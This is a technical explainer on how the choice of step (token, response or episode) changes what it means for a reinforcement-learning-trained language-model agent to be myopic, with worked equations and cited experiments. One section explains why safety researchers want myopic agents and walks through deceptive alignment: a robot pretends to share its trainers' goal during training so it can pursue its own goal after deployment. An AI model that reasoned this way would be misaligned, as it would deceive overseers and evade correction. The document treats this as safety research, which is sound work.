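# Step size and what it means for a language-model agent to be myopic

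## What are a step, a response and an episode for a language model?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The text it writes can run a program, search the web or edit a file, and it receives the result as more text. Researchers call an agent myopic when only the reward for its current step counts. Whether an agent is myopic therefore depends on what a step is, and for a language model several different units could reasonably be called a step.

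Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. It reads the bug report and writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is the unit of text a model emits at one time, usually a word or part of one), then a short command that opens a file. A program outside the model runs the command and returns the file's contents. The model reads them, reasons for roughly another 8,000 tokens and issues another command, continuing this way for thirty rounds. The project's tests run after the last round. The training system records a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

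A response is everything the model writes before the outside program replies, including the reasoning trace, where the model works towards its answer. A turn is a response and the reply to it. The episode in this example is the thirty turns from the bug report to the test results, after which training resets the files and starts again. It has about 240,000 tokens, thirty responses and one reward.

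These numbers are invented but typical. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Zhang (2026) describes agent runs of 10 to more than 100 turns, which routinely total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A single reward at the end is also common. *AdaStep* (2026), a method for training agents, assumes this kind of reward, with actions that may each run to thousands of tokens.

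Most of those tokens are never sent to the environment, meaning everything outside the agent. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on another training method, describes a format in which each response has a reasoning segment and a command, and only the command goes to the environment. The 8,000 tokens of reasoning affect the bug only through the command they lead to and through whatever the model rereads later.

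### What training adds up

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is the information it has to go on. It picks an action, then receives a single number as a reward and moves to a new state. This is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A language model is already a policy in this sense, since it takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

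Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that immediately follows the action at step $t$ (many papers write it as $r_t$). The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 1$ every later reward counts in full, while at $\gamma = 0.9$ the third reward in the sum counts for 0.81 of its value. The sum ends with the episode because the next episode begins without regard to how this one ended.

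How does a return change a model? Usually through a policy-gradient update, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils down to a single line of this form:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta \;\propto\; w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights before the update, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ for the weights after it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the weights so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely in state $s_t$. The factor $w_t$ is a score for how well things went, in the simplest case the return. A positive score moves the weights in that direction, and a negative score moves them in the opposite direction. Training makes the actions the model tried before a good result more likely, whether or not they helped, without showing it what it should have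 written.

In practice, an attempt's score is mostly relative to other attempts. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at the same bug and three of them pass the tests. The average reward is 0.375, so a simple method scores each passing attempt at +0.625 and each failing one at −0.375, and applies that score to every token of the attempt. All 240,000 tokens of a passing run become a little more likely, including those in wrong turns. Wrong turns also appear in failing runs, so their effect should average out over many attempts, but with runs this long that can take a great many. The problem of dividing a reward more sensibly among the actions that may have produced it is called credit assignment. Zhang makes the typical complaint that one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

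Myopia also depends on the optimization horizon, which is how far after an action a reward can fall and still count toward that action's score. Rewards beyond the horizon don't affect the weight update for that action, even if they are large and the agent can predict them.

### One action per token, or one per response

None of these equations defines what an action is. Language-model researchers mostly use two definitions, which *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making such training stable, calls the "token-level MDP" and the "response-level MDP".

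In the token-level model, each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the next state is that text with the new token added to the end. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) write this as $s_{t+1} = \mathrm{concat}(s_t, a_t)$ in *SeeUPO*. Within a single response, this transition is deterministic, and the only randomness is in which token the language model picks. When the language model uses tools, their output is also added to the text, so the next state depends partly on something the language model doesn't control.

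Rewards are sparse at the token level. An environment runs a command only when the command is complete, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches each turn's reward to the token that ends the response. The coding agent's rewards are sparser still, since only one of its 240,000 tokens receives a reward.

The response-level model treats the prompt as the state and the full response as one action. If training consists of one prompt and one answer, the episode ends after a single step. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent sees a situation, chooses once and receives a reward, with no later state. The model still produces its answer token by token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an update makes a response more likely by changing those token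 probabilities.

The response-level model extends easily to agents. The state at each turn is the prompt plus all earlier responses and tool outputs, and the coding episode has thirty steps instead of the token-level model's 240,000. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, compares the two training objectives. Training on single responses maximizes the expected value of one reward, $r(a)$, while training agents maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, a sum over many steps. Only the agent objective depends on $\gamma$.

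The token-level and response-level models both match how an agent works, since the network emits tokens one at a time and the environment receives only finished responses. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent has no contact with the environment between the tokens of one response, and proves that the two models can assign a run the same return when $\gamma = 1$. Researchers tend to choose between them by convenience. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) uses separate symbols for whole responses and for tokens, and both sets appear in the same section. Zhang uses the token-level model for reasoning problems and a turn-level model for agents, and also lists the segment, a unit between the token and the turn.

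The word "step" has other meanings too, and they cause a good deal of confusion. An optimizer takes a step each time it updates the weights, so "2,000 training steps" usually means 2,000 updates, each of which may draw on many episodes. "Step size" in optimization is the learning rate, which controls how far an update moves the weights, while in a discussion of myopia it is how much of the agent's activity counts as one action. Writers on reasoning use "step" for a single line of an argument. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, uses "time step (or turn)" to treat the two terms as equivalent, which is clear enough there but would be wrong in a paper that counts each token as a step.

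### Myopia and the reason for wanting it

In the textbook sense, an agent is myopic when $\gamma = 0$. The return is then just its first term, $G_t = R_{t+1}$, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic" because it is "concerned only with maximizing immediate rewards". *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents short-sightedly for safety, also treats myopic optimization as equivalent to $\gamma = 0$, or to a horizon of one step.

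But $\gamma$ discounts rewards per step, so its effect depends on what counts as a step. Suppose the coding agent is trained with $\gamma = 0$ and its tests pass after the thirtieth response. If each token is a step, the reward reinforces only the final token of that response. If each response is a step, it reinforces the whole thirtieth response, about 8,000 tokens, but none of the earlier ones. If the whole episode is one step, it reinforces everything the agent wrote, including work at turn 2 that becomes useful at turn 28. The model, the reward and $\gamma$ are the same in all three cases. Setting $\gamma = 0$ therefore doesn't determine how delayed a reward can be and still reinforce an action unless the step is also defined. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues bound a step by a reward or by a response from the environment that the policy could condition on.

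A discount factor of 1 is just as uninformative on its own. Lambert reports that nearly all reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a score for each response, sets $\gamma = 1$, because the score applies to the complete response and there is no principled reason to mark down its earlier tokens. This training is as far-sighted as possible over tokens but myopic over responses, because the episode ends with the response and nothing the user says or does next enters the sum of rewards.

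Short-sightedness is usually considered a defect because, as Sutton and Barto warn, an agent that takes the immediate reward can lose access to larger ones later. Safety researchers wanted short-sighted agents anyway, because an agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to prepare for them, and some of the worst things they feared from AI systems require preparation.

The main worry was a model that behaves well during training in order to behave differently afterwards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) named this deceptive alignment and illustrated it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want the robot to go to corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B. It gets two episodes in training and three in deployment. If it visits B during training, the trainers' algorithm rewrites its goal. In deployment, its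 goal can no longer change. A robot that goes to B at once gets there only once, because training then corrects it. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in all three deployment episodes. A robot that counts visits across all five episodes should therefore pretend to share the trainers' goal during training. A robot that counts only visits in the current episode goes straight to B, while the trainers can still see the problem and correct it. The paper's first condition for deceptive alignment is therefore that the model has a goal that extends across updates of its weights. Without such a goal, the model has no incentive to influence how the updates change it.

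The unit in that argument is the episode. Other arguments needed a smaller one. Evan Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making* (2020) has one model predict what a person will end up believing about a question, while a second model earns reward each time it shifts that prediction with new information. A far-sighted second model would dole out what it knows in tiny pieces and collect more reward over time. One that counts only the current step should reveal everything useful to it at once. The proposal asks for myopia per step for this reason, and Hubinger adds that ordinary reinforcement learning probably needs myopia per episode, to keep an agent from deceiving in some episodes so as to reach deployment and gain in others. (He also thought the per-step kind easier to verify.)

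A year later, Mark Xu and Hubinger wrote in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) that deception can be viewed as giving up reward now for reward later, which an agent with a discount rate of zero should never do. They added that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but doesn't guarantee it. Their test case is a button that gives a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, and the agent they hoped for presses it every time. A reader commented on the post to ask whether "episode" was the right word, since the text later switched to "timestep". The reply was that "episode" was correct, because the example lets an action in one episode affect the reward in another, which exposes far-sightedness that would otherwise stay hidden. The question was still a fair one, because "myopia" can refer to a guarantee about timesteps or a guarantee about episodes, and the two are very different.

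In an exercise for students, Sutton and Barto note that a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, torques on the tires, movements of the steering wheel and pedals, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one level over another, or whether the choice is free. The answer matters little for a driver, but what "myopic" means for a language model depends on whether a step is a token, a response or an episode. The question is then whether anything about these systems makes one unit the right one and, if not, what anyone can still claim by calling an agent myopic.

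## When does changing the step change what training rewards?

Training works the same way whether each token or the whole response counts as an action, provided there is a single reward at the end, no discount, and an update computed from responses the current model has just written. This is the simplest case, and a common one. Some algebra shows why the two choices are equivalent here and which changes to the setup make them differ.

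### One action or many, the same update

In symbols, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.2. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The logs of the three probabilities are −0.693, −0.693 and −0.223, and they add up to −1.609, which is the log of 0.2. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

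$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, uses this identity to compare the two kinds of update. If the whole response is one action, its reward $R(y)$ multiplies the entire sum. If each token is an action, each term in the sum gets its own multiplier, the return $G_t$ from that token onward:

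$$\hat g_{\text{one}} = R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad\quad \hat g_{\text{many}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With one reward at the end and $\gamma = 1$, every token has the same return, $R(y)$, so the two updates are identical for every response the model samples, not just on average. Subtracting the same average from both scores, as in the coding agent's +0.625 for a passing attempt, keeps the updates identical.

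The note corrects Jang's mistaken claim on a podcast that treating tokens as separate steps makes the update noisier, with variance that grows with the square of the length. The variance can grow that fast, but the cause is the length of the text. The variance of a sum of $T$ terms includes $T(T-1)/2$ covariances between pairs of terms, or about 29 billion for a run of 240,000 tokens. That count is the same whether the run is treated as one action or many.

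*Back to Basics* (2024) compares PPO, a widely used training algorithm that treats each token as an action, with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that here treats the whole response as one action. It argues that treating the response as one action, known as the bandit view, is enough for training on single responses. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* calls it "an interesting contradiction" that standard training learns its reward function under the bandit view and then optimizes token by token. In the simple case the two views don't conflict, because both lead to the same change in the weights.

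### Writing a boundary as a discount

When an agent's episode contains many responses, no single per-token $\gamma$ can make the agent myopic per response. The discount would have to be 1 within each response and 0 between responses.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one by replacing the constant with a function $\gamma(s, a, s')$ of the transition, meaning the current state, the action and the next state. If $\gamma_t$ is the discount on the transition that follows action $t$, the return becomes

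$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left( \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma_{t+j} \right) R_{t+k+1}$$

The immediate reward always counts in full because no discount applies to it. Every later reward is multiplied by all the discounts between the action and that reward, so a single discount of 0 removes that reward and everything after it. If all the discounts are equal, the formula is the ordinary return. To cover tasks that end and tasks that don't with one formula, White treats the end of an episode as a transition with a discount of 0, after which the agent carries on from a starting state.

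Any way of dividing a text into units can now take the form of a pattern of ones and zeros:

- Myopia per token puts a 0 after every token.
- Myopia per response puts a 1 after every token inside a response and a 0 after its last token.
- Myopia per episode puts a 1 everywhere, including across tool replies, and a 0 where the environment resets.

A response-level agent with $\gamma = 0$ is therefore a token-level agent with $\gamma = 1$ inside each response and $\gamma = 0$ at its end. *ShiQ* (2025), which adapts value-based reinforcement learning to language models, uses this construction. Its discount drops to 0 at the token that ends the text, or at the maximum length. The same construction applies to paragraphs, lines of reasoning and tool calls, as long as someone can say where each one ends.

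Where the discount is set to zero can change what an agent learns. In White's example, a taxi on a grid has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and each turn adds a small penalty that doubles when the passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0 at the moment of pickup, the taxi minimized its turns on the way to the passenger and ignored the trip afterwards. It then had to make more turns with the passenger aboard and finished with a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it took the later trip into account and finished with −7.7.

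A third version applied the zero whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, instead of only when it picked the passenger up. This taxi never delivered the passenger. Each time it left the pickup point, going back looked better than going on, because returning to that state cut off the penalties for the rest of the trip. The same problem can arise with language models, which largely control when a response ends. A model that is myopic per response can keep penalties it predicts out of its current score by ending the response before they arrive.

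### One early cost against three later ones

Suppose an agent is about to edit a file and can make a backup first. It chooses whether to do so with a single token. If it makes the backup, it immediately receives a reward of −1. If it doesn't, it receives a reward of −1 on three later occasions, whatever it writes after the choice. There are no other rewards, so the total is −1 with the backup and −3 without it.

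In one version of the task, the three penalties come in a second turn, after a tool has replied. An agent that is myopic per token compares −1 for making the backup with 0 for skipping it, and skips it. An agent that is myopic per response does the same, because its first response includes only the −1 for the backup. An agent that is myopic per episode compares −1 with −3 and makes the backup.

Suppose instead that the model writes everything in one response, with no tool replies in between. The response might be a long script that a checker scores line by line. The choice, the penalties and their order are the same as before.

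| Myopic per | Penalties in a second turn | Everything in one response |
|---|---|---|
| Token | −1 or 0: skips the backup | −1 or 0: skips the backup |
| Response | −1 or 0: skips the backup | −1 or −3: makes the backup |
| Episode | −1 or −3: makes the backup | −1 or −3: makes the backup |

The per-response agent changes its choice although the rewards are the same. The only difference in the return formula is the discount between the choice and the penalties, which is 0 in the two-turn version and 1 in the one-response version. If the model starts out making the backup half the time, the average score in the two-turn version is −0.5. Relative to that average, the backup token gets −0.5 and the token that skips it gets +0.5, so training makes the backup less likely. In the one-response version the average is −2, the backup token gets +1 and the other gets −1, so training makes the backup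 more likely.

In the two-turn version, the penalties still count in training, but toward the score of the second response, when the model can no longer avoid them, so training doesn't attribute them to the tokens that could have prevented them.

If the discount at the boundary is an intermediate value $g$, the backup is the better choice when $3g > 1$, that is, when $g$ is above one third. The discount of 0.1 that was enough for White's taxi would be too low here. With a constant discount $\gamma$ on every token, the better choice also depends on the amount of text. If all three penalties arrive together $n$ tokens after the choice, the backup is better when $3\gamma^n > 1$, which holds for delays of up to 109 tokens at $\gamma = 0.99$ and up to 1,098 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A few hundred extra tokens of reasoning between the choice and the penalties could reverse the decision, even though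 the file and the penalties are unchanged.

### Rewards along the way

The two updates match exactly only when there is a single reward. In Jang's second case, several tokens have rewards. The one-action update multiplies every token's term by the sum of all the rewards, including those from before that token, while the many-action update uses only the rewards from that token on. If a model earns a reward at token 500, the one-action update also credits it to token 900.

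That cancels out on average, because token 900 can't have affected a reward that had already arrived. The two updates have the same target, but the one-action version is noisier. Intermediate rewards change the target only when combined with a boundary or a discount, as in the backup example. Jang adds that language-model developers mostly score whole responses, because properties like passing the tests apply to the finished text and nobody has a good way to score single tokens.

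In practice, a run with "one final reward" often has small rewards throughout, because training usually includes a KL penalty for drifting from the probabilities of an earlier version of the model. Lambert notes that many implementations subtract this penalty from the reward before computing returns, while many others add it to the loss as a separate term for each token. Subtracting it from the reward penalizes a token for later drift as well as its own, whereas the separate term penalizes it only for its own. With the separate term, the same training run can therefore be far-sighted about the answer but myopic per token about drift.

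### Discounting by the token

A discount that looks mild can be extreme when it applies to every token. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses half its value every 69 tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models often reach, it is multiplied by $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all frameworks for training language models, not just those using human feedback, avoid such discounts by setting $\gamma = 1$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a further reason for this choice: the textbook setting requires $\gamma < 1$ only to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, and a response always ends.

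Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested lower discount factors. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces and trained it with PPO on mathematics problems, allowing up to 14,336 tokens per response. With no discount on the reward for correctness, the model scored 57.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark. It scored 55.2% with a discount factor of 0.999 and 47.9% with 0.99, the latter below its score of 50.4% before reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the scores were 3.8%, 1.7% and 0.2% respectively.

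With a lower discount factor, the model also wrote "alternatively" more often and gave up sooner on approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues call this "short-term thinking". They hypothesize that only the tokens just before the answer received much reward, so training undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible.

A shorter horizon helped with another reward in the same training, a penalty for repeated phrases. Discounting this penalty by 0.999 per token, while leaving correctness undiscounted, raised the MATH-500 score from 55.7% to 58.0%. That makes sense if the tokens responsible for a repetition are mostly close to it. The gain is small enough that it may not generalize, but the drop from discounting correctness by 0.99 per token is large and appears on all four benchmarks tested.

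Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, also discounted per token but got a quite different result. Their models wrote shorter answers and were about as accurate as before. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's average answer length fell from 218 tokens to 170, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On AIME 2025, Phi-4's fell from 1,264 tokens to 800, and its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 19.3%.

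Part of the explanation is that Ayoub and colleagues chose their discount with care, moving it as far from 1 as they could without hurting accuracy in training. But the two groups also used "discounting" for different calculations. Take a response of $T$ tokens with one reward $R$ at the end. Seen from the first token, the discounted return is $\gamma^{T-1}R$. The derivation in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) shows that the exact gradient of this quantity has an additional factor of $\gamma$ for each token already written. Token $t$ therefore gets

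$$\gamma^{t-1} \cdot \gamma^{T-t} R = \gamma^{T-1} R$$

which is the same for every token. The exact gradient doesn't favor late tokens over early ones. It just gives long responses a smaller reward. Ayoub and colleagues do essentially this, multiplying the reward of the whole response by $\gamma$ once for each reasoning token. Most implementations, including the formula Yeo and colleagues use, leave out the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$. Token $t$ then gets $\gamma^{T-t}R$, so the last tokens receive almost the full reward and the first ones almost nothing. The first method makes length expensive, while the second makes training short-sighted.

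Penalizing length too heavily can favor a policy with shorter answers over a more accurate one. Ayoub and colleagues prove that for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set is the most accurate one, with ties going to the policy whose successful answers are shortest. How close $\gamma$ must be depends on the problem. Suppose one policy uses 1,000 tokens and another uses 500. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the shorter one earns more reward only if it is at least 95% as accurate as the longer one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it earns more even if it is right only 1% of the time and the longer one is always right.

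When they discounted the entire response, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes dropped formatting tags the checker needed or cut zeros off long numbers. So they discounted only the reasoning. In White's terms, the discount is below 1 on reasoning tokens and 1 on the rest.

For agents that act over several turns, it can make sense to discount between actions but not between the tokens of one action. In *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) use one discount, $\gamma_w$, between the tokens of an action and another, $\gamma_a$, between actions. They show that token-level training has the same optimum as action-level training when $\gamma_w = 1$, and that when $\gamma_w$ is below 1, the gap between the two grows with the length of the action. With $\gamma_w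 = 0.95$, the first token of a 10-token command gets 63% of the command's immediate reward, while the first token of a 128-token command gets 0.15%.

Their experiments fit the analysis. Using the same discount for tokens and actions hurt performance in a cooking game and a household simulator, where commands had 5 to 10 tokens, and hurt it more in a coding task with actions of up to 128 tokens. In one household task, they kept the action discount $\gamma_a$ at 0.95 and lowered the token discount $\gamma_w$ from 0.95 to 0.5, and results got steadily worse. Removing both discounts didn't solve the problem, since $\gamma_a = 1$ did much worse than 0.95 in that task. Discounting helped when applied once per decision, but applying it to each token as well hurt performance. Lambert likewise expects discounting to become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls are distinct decisions with different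 long-term consequences.

### Value estimates, reused responses and clipping

Even at $\gamma = 1$, three common features of training algorithms can make the choice of step matter. The first is the learned value estimate, which in PPO usually comes from a second network, the critic, trained to predict the eventual reward from each partial response. A token's score then depends on how much the predicted reward rises after it. The usual formula adds up the changes in prediction after token $t$, giving a change $l$ tokens later a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, where $\lambda$ is another number between 0 and 1.

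Sample code in Lambert's book sets $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The return is undiscounted, but the direct contribution of a reward 1,000 tokens away to a token's score is multiplied by $0.95^{1000}$, about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The rest of that reward's influence has to come through the critic's predictions, so training can be more short-sighted than $\gamma$ suggests unless those predictions are perfect. At $\gamma = 1$, a bound from Hu and colleagues limits the average error in a token's score to twice the critic's largest error. A response-level method with a single prediction per prompt doesn't rely on a chain of predictions within the response.

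To save computing time, developers also make several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. The standard correction multiplies each score by the action's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If the action is the whole response, this ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the action is a single token, most methods use only that token's ratio.

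Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, work out how the two are related. Write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small. Then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

and training token by token approximates training on the whole response. The approximation gets worse with length. If each token of a 100-token response has become 0.1% more likely, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. For 10,000 tokens the product is about 22,000 and the approximation gives 11. (That is a bad case, since real changes go in both directions and partly cancel.) In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found that training on fresh responses was most stable with a basic policy gradient and this correction. Once they reused responses, they needed additional measures to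 keep training stable, including clipping.

Other researchers disagree about which ratio is right. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the whole-response and single-token ratios as correct for different objectives, and warns that the whole-response ratio can vary by several orders of magnitude in long agent runs. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a token-level score needs the product of the ratios up to and including that token, because the earlier tokens determine how likely the model is to reach it. If we ignore small numerical differences between the generation and training software, every ratio is 1 for fresh responses, so the choice of ratio has no effect.

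Clipping limits how much the model changes on one batch by ignoring further gains once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.01, well within the range, but the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000. Applying the same range to the whole response would therefore stop the update entirely, a difference that no choice of $\gamma$ reproduces. Clipping also affects methods such as GRPO, which score each attempt against the average of its group. Hu and colleagues show that these methods give every token a baseline that suits only the start of the response. The resulting error averages out in a plain update, but generally not in a clipped one.

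### What depends on the tokenizer

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model sees it, and different tokenizers cut the same text differently. One may treat the year 2024 as a single token, and another may split it into four digits. With one final reward and $\gamma = 1$, the split doesn't affect the scores, because every token gets the same one. It does affect them if rewards are discounted per token. If one tokenizer divides a text into 10,000 tokens and another divides it into 8,000, then at $\gamma = 0.999$ a reward at the end, discounted back to the beginning, is about seven times as large under the second tokenizer. A developer could adjust $\gamma$ to correct for the average difference, but not for every passage, because the ratio between the two token counts varies from passage to passage.

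*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) makes a related argument that lines of reasoning are a more stable unit for credit than tokens. The word "but" can be a different token depending on capitalization, spaces and attached punctuation, even though its role in an argument is the same. Suppose a line of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.7. One tokenizer may split it into three tokens that each add 0.1, and another into two tokens that add 0.25 and 0.05. The credit for individual tokens differs, but the total is 0.3 both times because the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value minus the starting value. The paper takes the beginning and end of each line of reasoning as given.

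Token counts can also matter when there is no discount. Lambert compares ways of averaging the loss over a batch. Dividing each response's loss by its own length gives each token a weight of 0.25 in a 4-token response and 0.14 in a 7-token response, whereas dividing by a fixed length gives these tokens equal weight. In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) set $\gamma = 1$ and compare several responses to the same prompt at the same token position. The 200th token of one response might be in the middle of a calculation while the 200th token of another is in its conclusion. A different tokenizer would change which parts of the responses the method compares.

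In a plain policy-gradient update, the product of the discounts between a token and a reward determines the reward's effect on the token. Two descriptions that assign the same products to the same text therefore train the model in the same direction, even if they count different numbers of steps between the token and the reward.

In the coding agent's run, a command at the end of turn 2 is 28 steps from the test results if a step is a response, about 224,000 if it is a token, and zero if it is the whole episode. With no discount before the reset, the reward reaches the command at full weight under all three definitions. With a cutoff after each response, none of the reward reaches the command, even if steps are counted in tokens.

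## Is a model trained to predict one token at a time myopic?

In pretraining, the longest stage of building a language model, the model reads existing text and predicts it one token at a time. The loss at each position is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the true next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The model then reads the true token, whatever it predicted, and moves to the next position (this is called teacher forcing). Training lowers the sum of the losses.

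Every prediction has its own score, which arrives at once. That sounds as myopic per token as training can be, but "myopic" can mean several things here. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three of them:

- Cognitive myopia means that the model doesn't think about later text at all.
- Prediction myopia, which the essay also calls value myopia, means that the model gives up no accuracy on the next token for the sake of accuracy on later ones.
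- Consequence-blindness means that the model chooses its outputs without regard to their effect on what comes later.

Pretraining discourages cognitive myopia and prediction myopia, but it favors consequence-blindness as long as the training text doesn't depend on the model's outputs.

Cognitive myopia is the easiest to rule out, because what is likely to come later is often the best guide to the next token. A model predicting the next move in a chess game does better if it works out the likely replies. Similarly, the word after "Someone who handles financial records is" may be "a" or "an", depending on the job title that follows, so a model that has already predicted "accountant" will predict "an" more accurately. Training would reward this lookahead even if it counted only the loss on "an".

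### Gradients that cross positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose architecture prevents prediction myopia. At each position, a transformer computes lists of numbers called hidden states and uses them to predict the next token. Later positions can read these hidden states through a mechanism called attention, so work done at position 10 can help the prediction at position 50.

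In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write out what this does to training. Imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. The loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, depends on the weights at that position and at every earlier one. The copies are really all the same $\theta$, so the gradient of the total loss over $n$ positions is

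$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there, while those with $j > i$ adjust it to improve a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first type and 2,016 of the second, though many of the second may be tiny. The loss does not discount the second type by how far ahead the prediction is. If a change to the weights raises the loss at one position by 0.01 and lowers the later losses by 0.02 in total, training favors the change.

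Setting $\gamma = 0$ after every token doesn't remove these terms in reinforcement learning either. The update still contains the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which runs back through the hidden states of every earlier token in $s_t$. The discount determines which rewards count toward the choice of a token, but not which earlier computations training adjusts to support that choice. So an agent that is myopic per token in its rewards can still learn to do computation at earlier tokens that helps it choose later ones.

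The model remains consequence-blind because the cross terms run through hidden states, not through the predicted token. During training, the model's prediction at one position is never fed in at the next, because the next input is the true token.

Suppose that after some phrase, 40% of training texts continue with token A and 60% with token B. After A, the rest of the text is perfectly predictable. After B, it adds 5 to the loss however good the model is. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

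$$-0.4 \log p - 0.6 \log (1-p) + 0.6 \times 5$$

The last term is 3 for any $p$, because B appears in 60% of the texts whatever the model predicts. The best $p$ is therefore 0.4, the true frequency. If each text instead continued from a token sampled from the model's prediction, the last term would be $5(1-p)$ and the best $p$ would be about 0.89. The model could then lower its loss by steering towards text that is easier to predict, but ordinary pretraining has no term that rewards this.

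A comment on the essay uses a toy model to show how prediction myopia can fail while consequence-blindness holds. A shared component $f$ reads a number $x$. A second component, $g_1$, uses $f$'s output to predict the $x$-th Fibonacci number, and a third, $g_2$, uses $f$'s output and the true $x$-th number to predict the one after it. For $x = 10$, the answers are 55 and 89. Suppose $g_2$ is too small to compute 89 unless it also receives 34, the number before 55. $g_1$ could pass it along by answering 55.0000000000034. Training never rewards this, because $g_2$ receives the true 55 rather than $g_1$'s answer, and the extra digits only make $g_1$'s answer worse. But training adjusts $f$ for both predictions, so if $f$ has limited capacity, training will make the prediction of 55 less accurate to improve the prediction of 89.

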